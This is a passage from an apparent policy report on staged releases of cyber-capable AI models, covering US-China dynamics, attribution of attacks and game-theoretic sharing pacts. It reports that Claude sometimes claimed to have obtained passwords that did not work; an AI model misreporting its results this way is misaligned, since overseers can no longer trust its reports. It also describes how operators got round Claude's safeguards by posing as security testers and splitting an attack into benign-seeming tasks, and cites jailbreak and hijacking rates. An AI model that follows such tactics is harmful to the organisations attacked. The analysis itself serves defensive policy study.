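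The largest weakness is that DeepSeek judges itself. The approving committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal and other teams, and invites outside experts when it thinks they are needed. DeepSeek records the safety margin for an L3 model only internally, so a foreign government couldn't check whether it was adequate. 程 considers quantifying that margin an open problem, and 刘 doubts that AI companies will keep to their own rules when safety conflicts with profit. However, DeepSeek has accepted some outside scrutiny. It commissioned Concordia AI to assess a version of V4-Pro, and Concordia published its findings in November.

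Other Chinese developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their flagship models. Before publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August, Z.AI reviewed the model and warned organisations about flaws in their systems, which gave them a small head start. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. That month, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

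It is too early to say that China is closing its models. DeepSeek repeated its commitment to open weights in the same policy, and *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source in July. But *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) had warned that the Chinese government's support for open-weight models was not guaranteed to continue.

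If Chinese developers withhold more of their best models, the lag between closed and open-weight models will probably grow. That would help defenders against criminals who depend on downloading models. It would also make the lag a worse measure of China's progress, because the comparison would leave out the strongest Chinese models.

### The case for regular American releases

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, wants American developers to release more open-weight models because it worries that businesses, universities and governments are coming to depend on Chinese ones. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open-weight models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones. The institute thinks Chinese models lead partly because American releases are irregular, so developers can't plan around the next one.

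American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. One proposal would require any company that claimed this protection to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

Defenders' needs are a particularly strong argument for the plan. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, but safeguards blocked their requests, so they finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Defenders who don't qualify for vetted access, or have no time to apply during an attack, can use an open-weight model immediately. The plan would give them an American alternative.

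The institute also argues that American models would be safer to build on. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's most secure model in 2025, using common methods of getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American comparison models. DeepSeek's models were also much easier to hijack, meaning that an attacker could redirect a program built on them. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, resisted hijacking at least as well as any of the DeepSeek models, so publishing weights doesn't make hijacking inevitable. Resistance to hijacking protects honest users of a model, but refusing malicious requests gives much less protection once the weights are public.

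The plan's main difficulty is deciding how capable the models that American companies release should be. If a new model is no better at attacking software than the strongest open-weight model, publishing it adds little risk and does not shorten existing head starts. But the institute wants American models to outperform their Chinese competitors, and if they do so in cyber ability too, each scheduled release would give defenders less time to finish repairs. The institute accepts that the range of models both good enough and safe enough to publish is narrow.

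A fixed schedule also creates pressure to publish a model that has failed its evaluation, or to pass it on weak evidence. Defenders would benefit from knowing the release date in advance, as long as the company was willing to delay the release. An American model could still attract users by being cheaper, more reliable or harder to hijack, without any advance in cyber ability. Evaluators would then have to retrain the model themselves before testing it, since attackers could retrain it on the day of release.

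## Can an observed reaction be traced to a release?

A supplier that wants to learn from one stage before opening the next has to work out which later events the release caused. Suppose intruders break into an allied power company a month after a new model comes out. The supplier would want to know who they were, whether they used the model, and whether they would have got in without it.

Each question needs different evidence, and answering one may not help with the others. A foreign intelligence service may have used the new model for a break-in it could have managed with older tools. A rival government may react to a model that nobody in its country has used, for example by spending more on its own models.

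| Question | Evidence that helps | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | Attack tools and servers, choice of targets, language, intelligence | Attackers share tools, steal accounts and imitate one another |
| Did they use the released model? | The provider's account logs, files left on servers | A provider sees only its own models |
| Would they have done it anyway? | Comparison with similar states, firms or periods that the release did not reach | Other causes often act at the same time |

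Intelligence such as an intercepted message may identify the attackers, mention the model and give their reasons. But governments rarely publish such material, so outsiders mostly have to judge from technical traces and timing.

### What Anthropic could see of GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

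The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude scanned networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

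Anthropic had good evidence that the group used its model, Claude, because the requests went through its servers. It also concluded that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person to direct each step. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader.

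The logs were less reliable about what happened on the targets' systems. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so a log entry recording a successful break-in didn't prove that one had happened. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only how the group used Claude. The group seems to have passed the access it gained to other teams, and Anthropic couldn't have seen their later work unless they used Claude too.

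The public evidence about who did it was much weaker. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic as having "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but the company's report doesn't give the basis for that confidence. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic relied on payment details, internet addresses, the operators' language, a tip from a government or something else.

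Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, notes that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of the computers they worked from. Investigators usually publish these, which lets other organisations search their own records for them and find out whether they were victims too. By contrast, the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners had recently released detailed indicators for a different Chinese espionage campaign.

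Murray, of the University of Melbourne, also wondered whether Claude Code could have performed these tasks as reliably as the report implied. Some other researchers called the report "made up" or accused Anthropic of exaggerating, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

Anthropic's account could still be true despite the lack of indicators. The company may have withheld them to protect victims or its detection methods, and it shared information with the authorities. But it also had a commercial interest in the story, since the same report recommends Claude for cyber defence. A foreign government deciding whether to retaliate against China would have needed more evidence than this account.

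The report also does not establish what the group could have done without Claude. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available hacking tools. A skilled team could have operated these itself, though it would probably have needed more people or more time. Anthropic had no comparable group working without Claude against which to measure the difference.

### Better evidence and harder cases

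Anthropic's next major case against a state group was easier to check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes GTG-20006, which spied on Ukrainian and European governments and on drone makers. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage operation. Anthropic also names the group's malware and one operator's online handle. In July, Microsoft had published its own account of one of the group's methods, hijacking hotel internet connections. Outsiders can compare the two accounts, although they still can't read the logs.

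The same report explains why attackers are getting harder to identify. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated, many-sided attack as a sign of a well-funded state. Anthropic no longer considers this sign reliable, because individuals with AI tools have run campaigns that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. More capable models can therefore remove one of the clues to who is using them.

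Account records can also point to the wrong person. In one criminal case, an attacker stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The provider's records would at first have led to the company, not the attacker. Resold accounts create the same problem because the registered customer may not know who is sending the requests.

The 2026 report's most useful result for a staged release may be that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, though one case of illicit distillation involved a model of that class. The cyber cases, which ran from December 2025 to August 2026, involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is some evidence that restricting the strongest models kept known attackers away from them, but it covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

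Officials may suspect misuse that the provider hasn't found. According to Techyes, Semafor reported that the White House imposed the June 2026 controls partly because it feared that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The White House did not confirm this, and Trump's adviser David Sacks discussed only the possibility of bypassing the models' safeguards in a public post. Anthropic's logs could have helped to show whether the group had access, though they would have been less useful if it had worked through a legitimate customer's account.

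### When the model runs on the attacker's own machines

If GTG-1002 had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer, including Anthropic, would have had account records, requests or usage rates in which to detect the attack. The attackers could have kept logs, but they could also have deleted or altered them.

The victims would still have had some evidence, perhaps scans of their networks, attempts to log in with stolen passwords, and the exploit itself. This evidence can help identify the attackers, especially if they reuse a server from an earlier campaign. It seldom identifies the model they used, because different models and human programmers can write similar exploits. Unusual speed suggests that the attack was automated, but it doesn't show whose system the attackers used.

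Investigators may not be able to identify the model used in an attack even from how the attack was organised. In 2025, Anthropic described a system in which several copies of Claude worked on different parts of a break-in, but anyone can now download software that arranges other models in much the same way. To find out which model was used, investigators would probably need to seize the computers, recruit an insider or find prompts that the attacker had carelessly left on a server.

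Attackers who know that providers monitor hosted models have a reason to avoid them. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed Anthropic's findings, warns that more sophisticated attackers may use open models or other providers to escape monitoring. A provider's records could then overstate the share of attackers who are amateurs. If the provider sees little misuse after a hosted release, it can't conclude that skilled attackers have lost interest in AI. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer count how many amateurs misuse the model either.

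### Did China react to Mythos or to something else?

It is harder to establish whether a rival would have acted anyway than whether somebody used a model, because no log records what would have happened otherwise. China's responses to Mythos and the June controls show this.

People in China paid attention. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a newsletter's collection of reactions from April 2026, describes the Chinese technology press as grudgingly respectful. One anonymous security researcher thought it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC were more worried, because Chinese software suppliers would get neither the model nor the early information about flaws.

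In August, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources who said Chinese officials feared Mythos could become an offensive cyber weapon and resented China's exclusion even from ordinary use. The officials were drafting countermeasures, including possible sanctions on American AI firms, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. But The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* adds that they had no immediate plans to act and were preparing in case Washington moved against Chinese companies. If the sources are right, Mythos caused concern, but Bloomberg's report doesn't show that it caused any action.

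The table lists some of the events that an analyst would have to disentangle.

| Date (2026) | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Analysts warn of a widening gap in cyber defence |
| Early June | Anthropic expands Glasswing; Trump signs his order on AI | Foreign Ministry criticises rivalry over AI |
| 9–12 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Commerce restricts them | – |
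| 22 June | – | Commerce Ministry restricts exports to ten American entities |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts its controls | – |
| July | Officials accuse Moonshot of distillation | Regulators reportedly consider limiting foreign access to Chinese models; Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| September | Agencies publish a warning about distillation; Anthropic's chief executive calls for continued chip controls | Foreign Ministry criticises "fearmongering" |

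Some of the Chinese behaviour continued an existing trend. On 4 June, Li (2026), of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, argued in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that Mythos gave "even greater urgency" to China's goal of technological independence. Li was therefore presenting Mythos as a further reason to pursue a goal China already had. The article appeared a week before the American controls, so the controls can't explain Li's argument.

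In June, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released a model that security researchers said could match the latest American ones at finding bugs, according to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*. Mythos had been announced about two months earlier, so work on Z.ai's model was probably well under way by then. Z.ai may have hurried the last stages or emphasised cyber skills in response to Mythos, but the release date alone can't show that.

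The Chinese Foreign Ministry's language on AI changed little between June and September 2026. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* records Mao as saying that contest and rivalry should not dominate AI. In September, the ministry again called on all parties to work together, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). Without the June statement for comparison, a reader could easily mistake the September one for a new position.

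#### Too many causes at once

The June controls came three days after Anthropic released the models and one day after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI policy. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), written three days after the controls, discusses the essay and the controls together. If a Chinese official changed a plan that week, the release, the essay or the controls could have been the reason.

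It is unclear what the controls changed for China, because Anthropic already barred Chinese-controlled firms. The order mainly showed Chinese officials how Washington regarded these models, but that soon became confusing when the government withdrew the restrictions. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile.

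Events can also be close in time without being connected. Ten days after the controls began, China restricted exports to ten American entities. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said it was responding to Washington's list of "Chinese military companies". A government may have other reasons besides the one it states, but this one fits the targets and the usual pattern of such disputes better than retaliation for the AI controls does.

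The ministry's summer statement on distillation also had a more immediate cause than Mythos, since it responded to American threats of sanctions over Kimi K3. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation with commentary, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that both countries commonly use the technique.

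Several events also overlapped in September. On the day Amodei published an essay calling for continued chip controls, a top Chinese security official published one accusing "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold others back. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports on both essays. The official could hardly have written a reply to Amodei that quickly. The American warning about distillation a few days earlier and the approaching summit between Trump and Xi Jinping are more plausible triggers.

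#### Delay, secrecy and display

Governments may take months to react. Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's best models. The regulators could have been responding to Mythos in April, the American controls in June or the progress of Chinese models. The export ban that China proposed in October and DeepSeek's December policy are even harder to attribute to one event. An observation period long enough to capture such reactions would also include more possible causes.

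Important reactions may also stay hidden. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 15, 2026* contains no question about the American controls, and neither does the ministry's transcript for the next day. We can infer little from this about what officials thought, because spokespeople mostly answer what journalists ask.

The computing power behind a secret response would be hard to measure. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* points out that satellite images can show a data centre but not which chips it contains or how heavily anyone uses them. In July, four of the newsletter's writers put the chance that China would keep its first Mythos-level model inside laboratories and ministries at 10, 15, 20 and 45 per cent. They had much the same public evidence but interpreted it differently. One, for example, gave weight to China's history of secret weapons programmes,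 and another to the quiet release of Kimi K3.

A rival may also tailor its visible reaction to its audience. That month Xi praised openness in AI and stressed safety in the same speech. One of the four writers suspected that the speech was aimed mainly at foreign audiences. He compared it with Xi's 2017 defence of global trade, which he thought China's later economic coercion had contradicted. The planned September summit gave Chinese officials another reason to sound friendly, whatever they were doing in private.

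Staged release makes this problem worse if the rival knows that its behaviour will affect the next gate. It could appear restrained to win access, or exaggerate its progress to make restrictions seem pointless. In June a founder of Z.ai said that China would have a Mythos-level model before the end of the year. This may have been an honest forecast, but he also had reason to impress investors, customers and American officials.

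### How much one reaction should change your mind

Under Bayes' rule, how far an observation should move a belief depends on how likely the observation would be if the belief were true and how likely it would be if the belief were false.

Suppose a supplier thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its release provokes a rival to try to accelerate its own AI programme. If the release does provoke the rival, the chance of an acceleration is 80 per cent rather than 100, because the rival may lack chips or money. If it doesn't, the chance is 60 per cent, because the rival was already likely to speed up. These numbers are invented.

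The supplier then sees an acceleration. Its new estimate is:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 57%

The observation barely changes the estimate. If the rival had only a 10 per cent chance of accelerating without provocation, the same observation would raise the estimate to 89 per cent.

| | Background chance 0.6 | Background chance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before observing anything | 50% | 50% |
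| After seeing an acceleration | 57% | 89% |
| After seeing none | 33% | 18% |
| Chance that an observed acceleration needed the release | 14% | 78% |

The last row measures something different from the rows above it. In 100 cases with the higher background chance, the release provokes the rival in 50, and the rival accelerates in 40 of those. It also accelerates in 30 of the other 50. If the rival's own plans are the same in both groups, 30 of the 40 accelerations in the provoked group would have happened anyway, so only 10 of the 70 needed the release. A supplier could therefore be right that its releases put pressure on a rival but wrong to blame a particular acceleration on a release.

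Secrecy and display both make observations less informative in the example with the lower background chance. If the rival hides half of its accelerations, seeing none lowers the estimate to 39 per cent instead of 18. If it hides nothing, but fakes an acceleration in half the cases where there isn't one, seeing an apparent acceleration raises the estimate to 62 per cent instead of 89.

China probably had a high chance of accelerating its AI development in 2026 even without Mythos, because it had several strong developers and a long-standing policy of self-reliance. Another good Chinese model in the months after Mythos was therefore weak evidence that Mythos had provoked an acceleration. An emergency order for every state bank to search its software for flaws would have been stronger evidence of a reaction, because there was less reason to expect such an order without Mythos.

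### Designing stages that teach something

A supplier can draw better inferences if, before the release, it writes down which reactions would count, by what date, and how likely each would be with and without the release. Otherwise an analyst can look back over many events and pick whichever one fits. The list should favour actions that are hard to fake, such as moving staff or buying chips, over speeches.

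A rival that learns what is on the list can hide those actions or stage them. The supplier could keep the list secret and publish only a digital fingerprint of it, as Anthropic does with software flaws. The probabilities would still be expert guesses, because there are few comparable releases to learn from, and ChinaTalk's four writers show how far experts can disagree.

Staggered release dates help separate the effect of access from that of events that affect every country. If one group of countries gets a model in March and another in June, and each changes its behaviour soon after its own date, a single outside event is a less likely explanation. The evidence is stronger if the supplier draws the order by lot, because the supplier then can't have chosen the countries that were about to change anyway.

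A handful of states can't provide much statistical evidence. Suppose the supplier randomly picks two of four states for early access, and exactly those two react. There are six ways to choose two states from four, so chance alone would produce this match one time in six. With three states out of six, it would be one time in 20. Governments are also unlikely to let a lottery decide which allies get access first, and a rival may react to the first announcement and ignore the later release dates.

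Observing more releases doesn't solve the problem quickly either. With the higher background chance in the Bayesian example, a supplier would need to see an acceleration after each of eight releases before its estimate passed 89 per cent. Those observations would also have to be independent, which is unrealistic for one government following one long-term plan.

Comparison groups that the release doesn't reach, like those in Mosk's study, are easier to find for firms than for states. Researchers can't observe how China would have acted if it had never heard of Mythos, and countries that resemble China in some ways differ greatly from it in computing power and military ambition.

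Comparing fields within one country may be more practical. If China's spending on AI for cyber defence jumped after a cyber release while its spending on medical AI stayed on its earlier trend, the release would be a more convincing explanation than a general technology drive. The comparison would fail if the government had taken the extra money from medical AI, or if both fields depended on the same general-purpose models.

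Pauses between steps reduce the number of possible causes of a reaction, provided the supplier changes one thing at a time. In June 2026, American developers and officials released, restricted and restored models within a month, which left little chance of tracing any one reaction to its cause. A supplier also can't stop a competitor's release or a trade dispute from interrupting a pause.

The pause also has to last longer than the reaction takes. Western governments could see within days or weeks whether Russia had answered a new weapon for Ukraine with an attack on NATO, but a reaction to an AI release, such as a new budget or data centre, may take a year to appear. By then an open-weight model may have caught up, and defenders outside the first group will have waited a year for access. A supplier could use a pause of a few weeks to look for quick reactions, such as misuse in its logs or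 emergency orders to foreign banks, but it would have to decide whether to start the next stage without knowing about slower reactions.

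## Should a rival ever be given access?

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a representative of a Chinese think tank at a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace meeting in Singapore asked the company for access to the model. Anthropic refused. Ámbito's *China intentó acceder a un avanzado modelo de inteligencia artificial de Anthropic* reports that this was not a formal request from Beijing, but that American officials thought it probably had official backing.

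Anthropic already barred Chinese-controlled companies, so the refusal was no surprise. It is harder to decide whether to deny a rival all access, because "access" can mean anything from a software patch to a model's full weights.

### Reasons to share

A rival that expects to be denied access has a strong reason to build its own model quickly, and developers who rush take fewer precautions. If the leading state shares some of its results and the rival holds back from the most dangerous work in return, both may avoid accidents.

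Sharing might also reassure a rival that fears domination. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a government that believes American AI will soon threaten its country's survival. Such a government might attack first, while it still can, even if its belief is wrong.

The third reason is that rivals run much of the same software, and an attack on a widely used open-source library affects users in many countries. If a Chinese router maker found and fixed flaws in its routers sooner, its foreign customers would benefit too.

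### Reasons to refuse

A model that finds software flaws would be useful to a foreign intelligence service as soon as it got access. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called America's lead in AI the best defence against Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. Anthropic takes a similar position. In a policy paper from May, it warned that letting China catch up could lead to AI-powered mass surveillance, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI* (2026).

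Access would also speed up imitation. A rival with vetted access to Mythos could collect the answers that Fable, the public version, blocks.

The supplier also has trouble enforcing the rival's promises in return for access. A rival might agree to stop some line of research or not to attack foreign power grids, but the supplier could rarely check, and no court could compel either state to keep its word. Economists and political scientists have studied when such bargains can survive without a court to enforce them.

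### A pact that enforces itself

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain between a leader and a laggard. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

In each period, both states decide whether to pay for AI research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause a failure that harms both states. A breakthrough called "transformative AI" lies an unknown distance away. It benefits whichever state reaches it first and harms the other.

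Under the pact, the laggard does no research towards the breakthrough. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader does not share the final discovery, which completes transformative AI. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the pact ends for good and both go back to what they would do without one, usually racing.

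An example with invented numbers shows how much the leader gives up by sharing. Suppose each discovery is worth 1 per period. The two states split that value equally if both have the discovery, and the leader keeps all of it if only the leader does. If the leader has ten discoveries and the laggard has eight of them, the leader receives 6 and the laggard 4. The leader then makes an eleventh. If it shares nothing, it receives 7 and the laggard still receives 4. If it shares an older discovery, it receives 6.5 and the laggard 4.5. Sharing therefore leaves the leader with 0.5 less in every later period. In return, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first and avoids the failures that the laggard's research would have caused.

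The pact can hold without outside enforcement because the laggard's knowledge keeps up with the leader's. If the leader cheats, the laggard can rejoin the race with as good a chance of winning as it had at the start. If the laggard cheats, it would lose a steady supply of tested discoveries and have to pay for its own research.

Whether both states prefer a pact to a race depends on the size of the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the pact works at only one gap size.

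| Gap, in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would share | Prefers to race, because it might win | Race |
| 2 | Would share | Accepts | Pact |
| 3 or more | Prefers to race, because it will probably win | Would accept | Race |

In that example, losing the race is four times as bad as winning it is good. When Stafford and Trager make losing only as bad as winning is good, the pact fails however far apart the leader and the rival are, because the leader no longer fears defeat enough to give something up for safety. Making defeat worse can therefore make a deal possible.

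Whether the states race also depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If these discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even if the leader shares nothing. The states race however large the gap is when the discoveries are worth a great deal, because neither will forgo them.

#### Why not simply pay?

Instead of sharing its knowledge, the leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race, and some bargains work only this way. But each discovery then widens the gap, until the laggard is too far behind to be a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before that point, and a leader that foresees that will stop paying even earlier, so the deal can collapse before it begins. Payment fails and sharing works mainly when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far away.

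In a footnote, Stafford and Trager also mention compensating the laggard by letting it use the technology without learning how it works. Such hosted access seems to have the same weakness as cash, because the laggard gains little of the knowledge it would need to race, and so its threat fades. The supplier can end access at any time, which makes the arrangement safe for the supplier but a poor guarantee for the rival. A rival that distilled the model would regain some of its threat, but few suppliers would want to rely on that.

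#### Does the model fit the United States and China?

Stafford and Trager find that a pact can survive without perfect monitoring, for some values of their model's inputs, in two extensions of the model. In one, the laggard can research in secret. In the other, the leader can hide its discoveries and so shares on a fixed schedule. They also argue that large-scale cheating would show in hiring and purchases. That is less reassuring for the use of computing power, which is hard to observe from outside.

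The other conditions are harder to meet. In the model, each state acts as one player, but in practice China would have to restrain at least seven capable developers that publish their weights, and Washington would need American companies to hand over discoveries they hope to sell. There is also no agreed unit for measuring the gap between the two countries. American officials used to put their lead at about six months, and Ámbito reports that some in government and industry now think it is at least nine. No one knows whether a pact would work with a gap of either size.

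On the question of what to share, Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Most countries gave up nuclear weapons under the treaty, and Article IV promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. Countries that could have built a bomb within a decade had refused to sign without something in return. Stafford and Trager count nine nuclear-armed states, although about 40 could build the weapons. They acknowledge that security guarantees also helped, and that some studies link civilian assistance to a higher chance that a country will pursue weapons.

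Civilian and military uses were hard to separate with nuclear reactors, even though inspectors could measure the nuclear material. They are harder to separate with AI models, because the same skills can be used for both repair and attack. A pact with a rival would need a valuable technology that the leader could share without giving away much of the dangerous technology.

### Sharing what nobody can take back

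In Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader gives and the laggard abstains. States could also exchange things of the same kind, such as safety research. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study such exchanges between two players, who each choose a level of cooperation that they can later raise but never lower. Cooperating makes a player worse off and benefits the other, so each is tempted to let the other do more.

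In an invented example, two states each choose how much to share in total. In every round, a state gains 1 for each unit the other has shared and loses *x*²/2 for sharing a total of *x* itself. The loss rises faster than the amount shared because later units are more sensitive. The best equal outcome is for both to share 1 unit, which gives each 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per round. Both value the next round at 90 per cent of the present one.

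Suppose two rival states agree to share everything at once. If they can withdraw what they share, a state that cheats gets 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while a state that keeps its word gets 0.5 in every round, worth 5 in total, so neither cheats. If they can't withdraw it, a state that cheats gets 1 in every round, worth 10 in total, so both would rather cheat.

Two rival states can still cooperate by sharing gradually. A state will take its next step if it expects the other's following step to be worth at least as much, after discounting. In the example, each can share 0.45 in the first round, then raise its total to 0.56, 0.63 and 0.67 in the next three. After ten rounds the total is about 0.77, and it never passes 0.9. The steps shrink because each state has less future cooperation left to lose.

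The two states stop short of 1 unit because, near the best level, the last unit harms the giver almost as much as it benefits the receiver. The receiver reciprocates a round later, when the return is worth slightly less, so the giver would lose by the exchange. Lockwood and Thomas prove that this shortfall exists however patient the players are, provided that harms and benefits change smoothly. The shortfall may be small, and in the example both states still get 99 per cent of the best payoff. If they valued the next round at only half the present one, they would stop at 0.5 units and get 75 per cent.

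The result applies well to safety methods and repaired flaws, which states can share in small pieces and cannot take back. It applies badly to a model's weights, because they would be handed over all at once and a rival that had them could stop cooperating the next day. Both sides must also be able to see what the other has shared and must expect the exchange to continue. If both knew which round would be the last, neither would share anything in it, so neither would have a reason to share in the round before.

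### Why a much stronger state is hard to believe

Both models assume that each side could still hurt the other by walking away. Patell and Guest consider a case where one side can't. They imagine that the United States gains AI powerful enough to "trample" its adversaries or threaten their survival as states, and ask how it could convince them beforehand that it wouldn't. They stress that nobody knows whether AI could give a country such an advantage.

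The first difficulty Patell and Guest raise is a shift in power. A promise made today has to hold in a future where breaking it would do the state far less harm. Suppose a state would lose 10 in reputation by breaking the promise and gain 100 by exploiting its advantage. An aggressive government would make the promise, wait, and break it. A peaceful government would make the same promise, so the rival couldn't use it to tell which kind of government it faces. The promise would distinguish them only if the penalty for breaking it exceeded 100. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties could be so large, partly because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary.

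The second difficulty is that intentions change. A sincere government may lose an election, or its leaders may want more once they can get it. The US government's reversals on the diffusion rule and Anthropic's models gave foreign governments some reason to worry about this.

Making it difficult for the United States to trample on other countries' sovereignty would help more than promising not to. Patell and Guest call such measures "foreclosure guarantees". They also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that shape a model's behaviour, using hardware to prevent certain capabilities, and changing the internal procedures for using powerful systems. A rival would need some access to American systems to confirm that any of these measures were in place. Patell and Guest regard other measures, such as holding something in escrow, as speculative.

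Reassuring a rival is easier if it is uncertain. To see a reason for war, it has to believe that an overwhelming advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, and that the United States would use it to trample others. If it put each of these at 50 per cent, given the ones before, it would see a 12.5 per cent chance of being trampled. Measures that halved only the third probability would lower this to about 6 per cent. The rival may also need reassurance only until it catches up. Promising restraint is a separate policy from sharing, which would narrow the gap so that the rival relied less on the promise.

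### Two American offers to Moscow

The United States twice offered to share strategic technology with the Soviet Union. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from mining uranium to processing it. The United States would disclose its knowledge in stages as the authority took shape. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the controls were working.

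The Soviet Union objected to that order because it would have had to open its mines and factories to inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko proposed instead to ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing bombs within three months. Moscow also refused to give up its veto over the punishment of violators, and it expected the United States and its friends to dominate the authority. Meanwhile, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, and on 1 August President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which barred sharing even with Britain.

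The Commission endorsed the plan's main ideas in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union already had a weapons programme and information from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, so it had less to gain from the disclosures than it seemed. It tested its own bomb in 1949. In Stafford and Trager's terms, the Soviet Union may have been a laggard too close to the leader to accept the offer.

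In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles, and he later said that the United States would share it with the Soviet Union. He repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, when they discussed eliminating ballistic missiles. Gorbachev told him that he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil equipment or dairy machinery.

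Soviet leaders also feared that a shield would let the United States strike first and then stop the few missiles that survived. Gorbachev wanted to confine the research to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

Reagan may well have been sincere when he offered to share missile defenses with the Soviet Union. But he was due to leave office in January 1989, long before any shield could be ready, so a later president would have had to keep the promise. That president would have had a good reason to break it, because knowing how a shield works helps an attacker get past it. Sharing a model that finds software flaws poses the same problem, because it could help a rival attack the systems the model is used to protect.

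Both offers required Moscow to make a sacrifice or accept a danger early and trust the United States to deliver the main benefit later. Small deliveries at the start would have given Soviet leaders better evidence than a promise, though they would not have ended the conflict between the two countries. American refusals to sell ordinary machinery instead gave Soviet leaders reason to doubt that the United States would deliver.

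### What a supplier could share first

The table orders five things a supplier could share, from the least useful for attack to the most.

| What the supplier shares | Can it undo this? | Help to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired flaws | No | Little once users have installed the repair, more before then |
| Safety methods, such as ways to test or isolate a model | No | Usually little, though a test that draws out a dangerous ability also shows how to obtain it |
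| Limited hosted access, such as a scanner that checks a company's own code and suggests patches | It can end future use but can't recover results | Moderate, since the results include flaws not yet repaired |
| Full hosted access, including help with exploits | The same, and the rival may keep exploits or a distilled model | Large, though the supplier may see some of the use |
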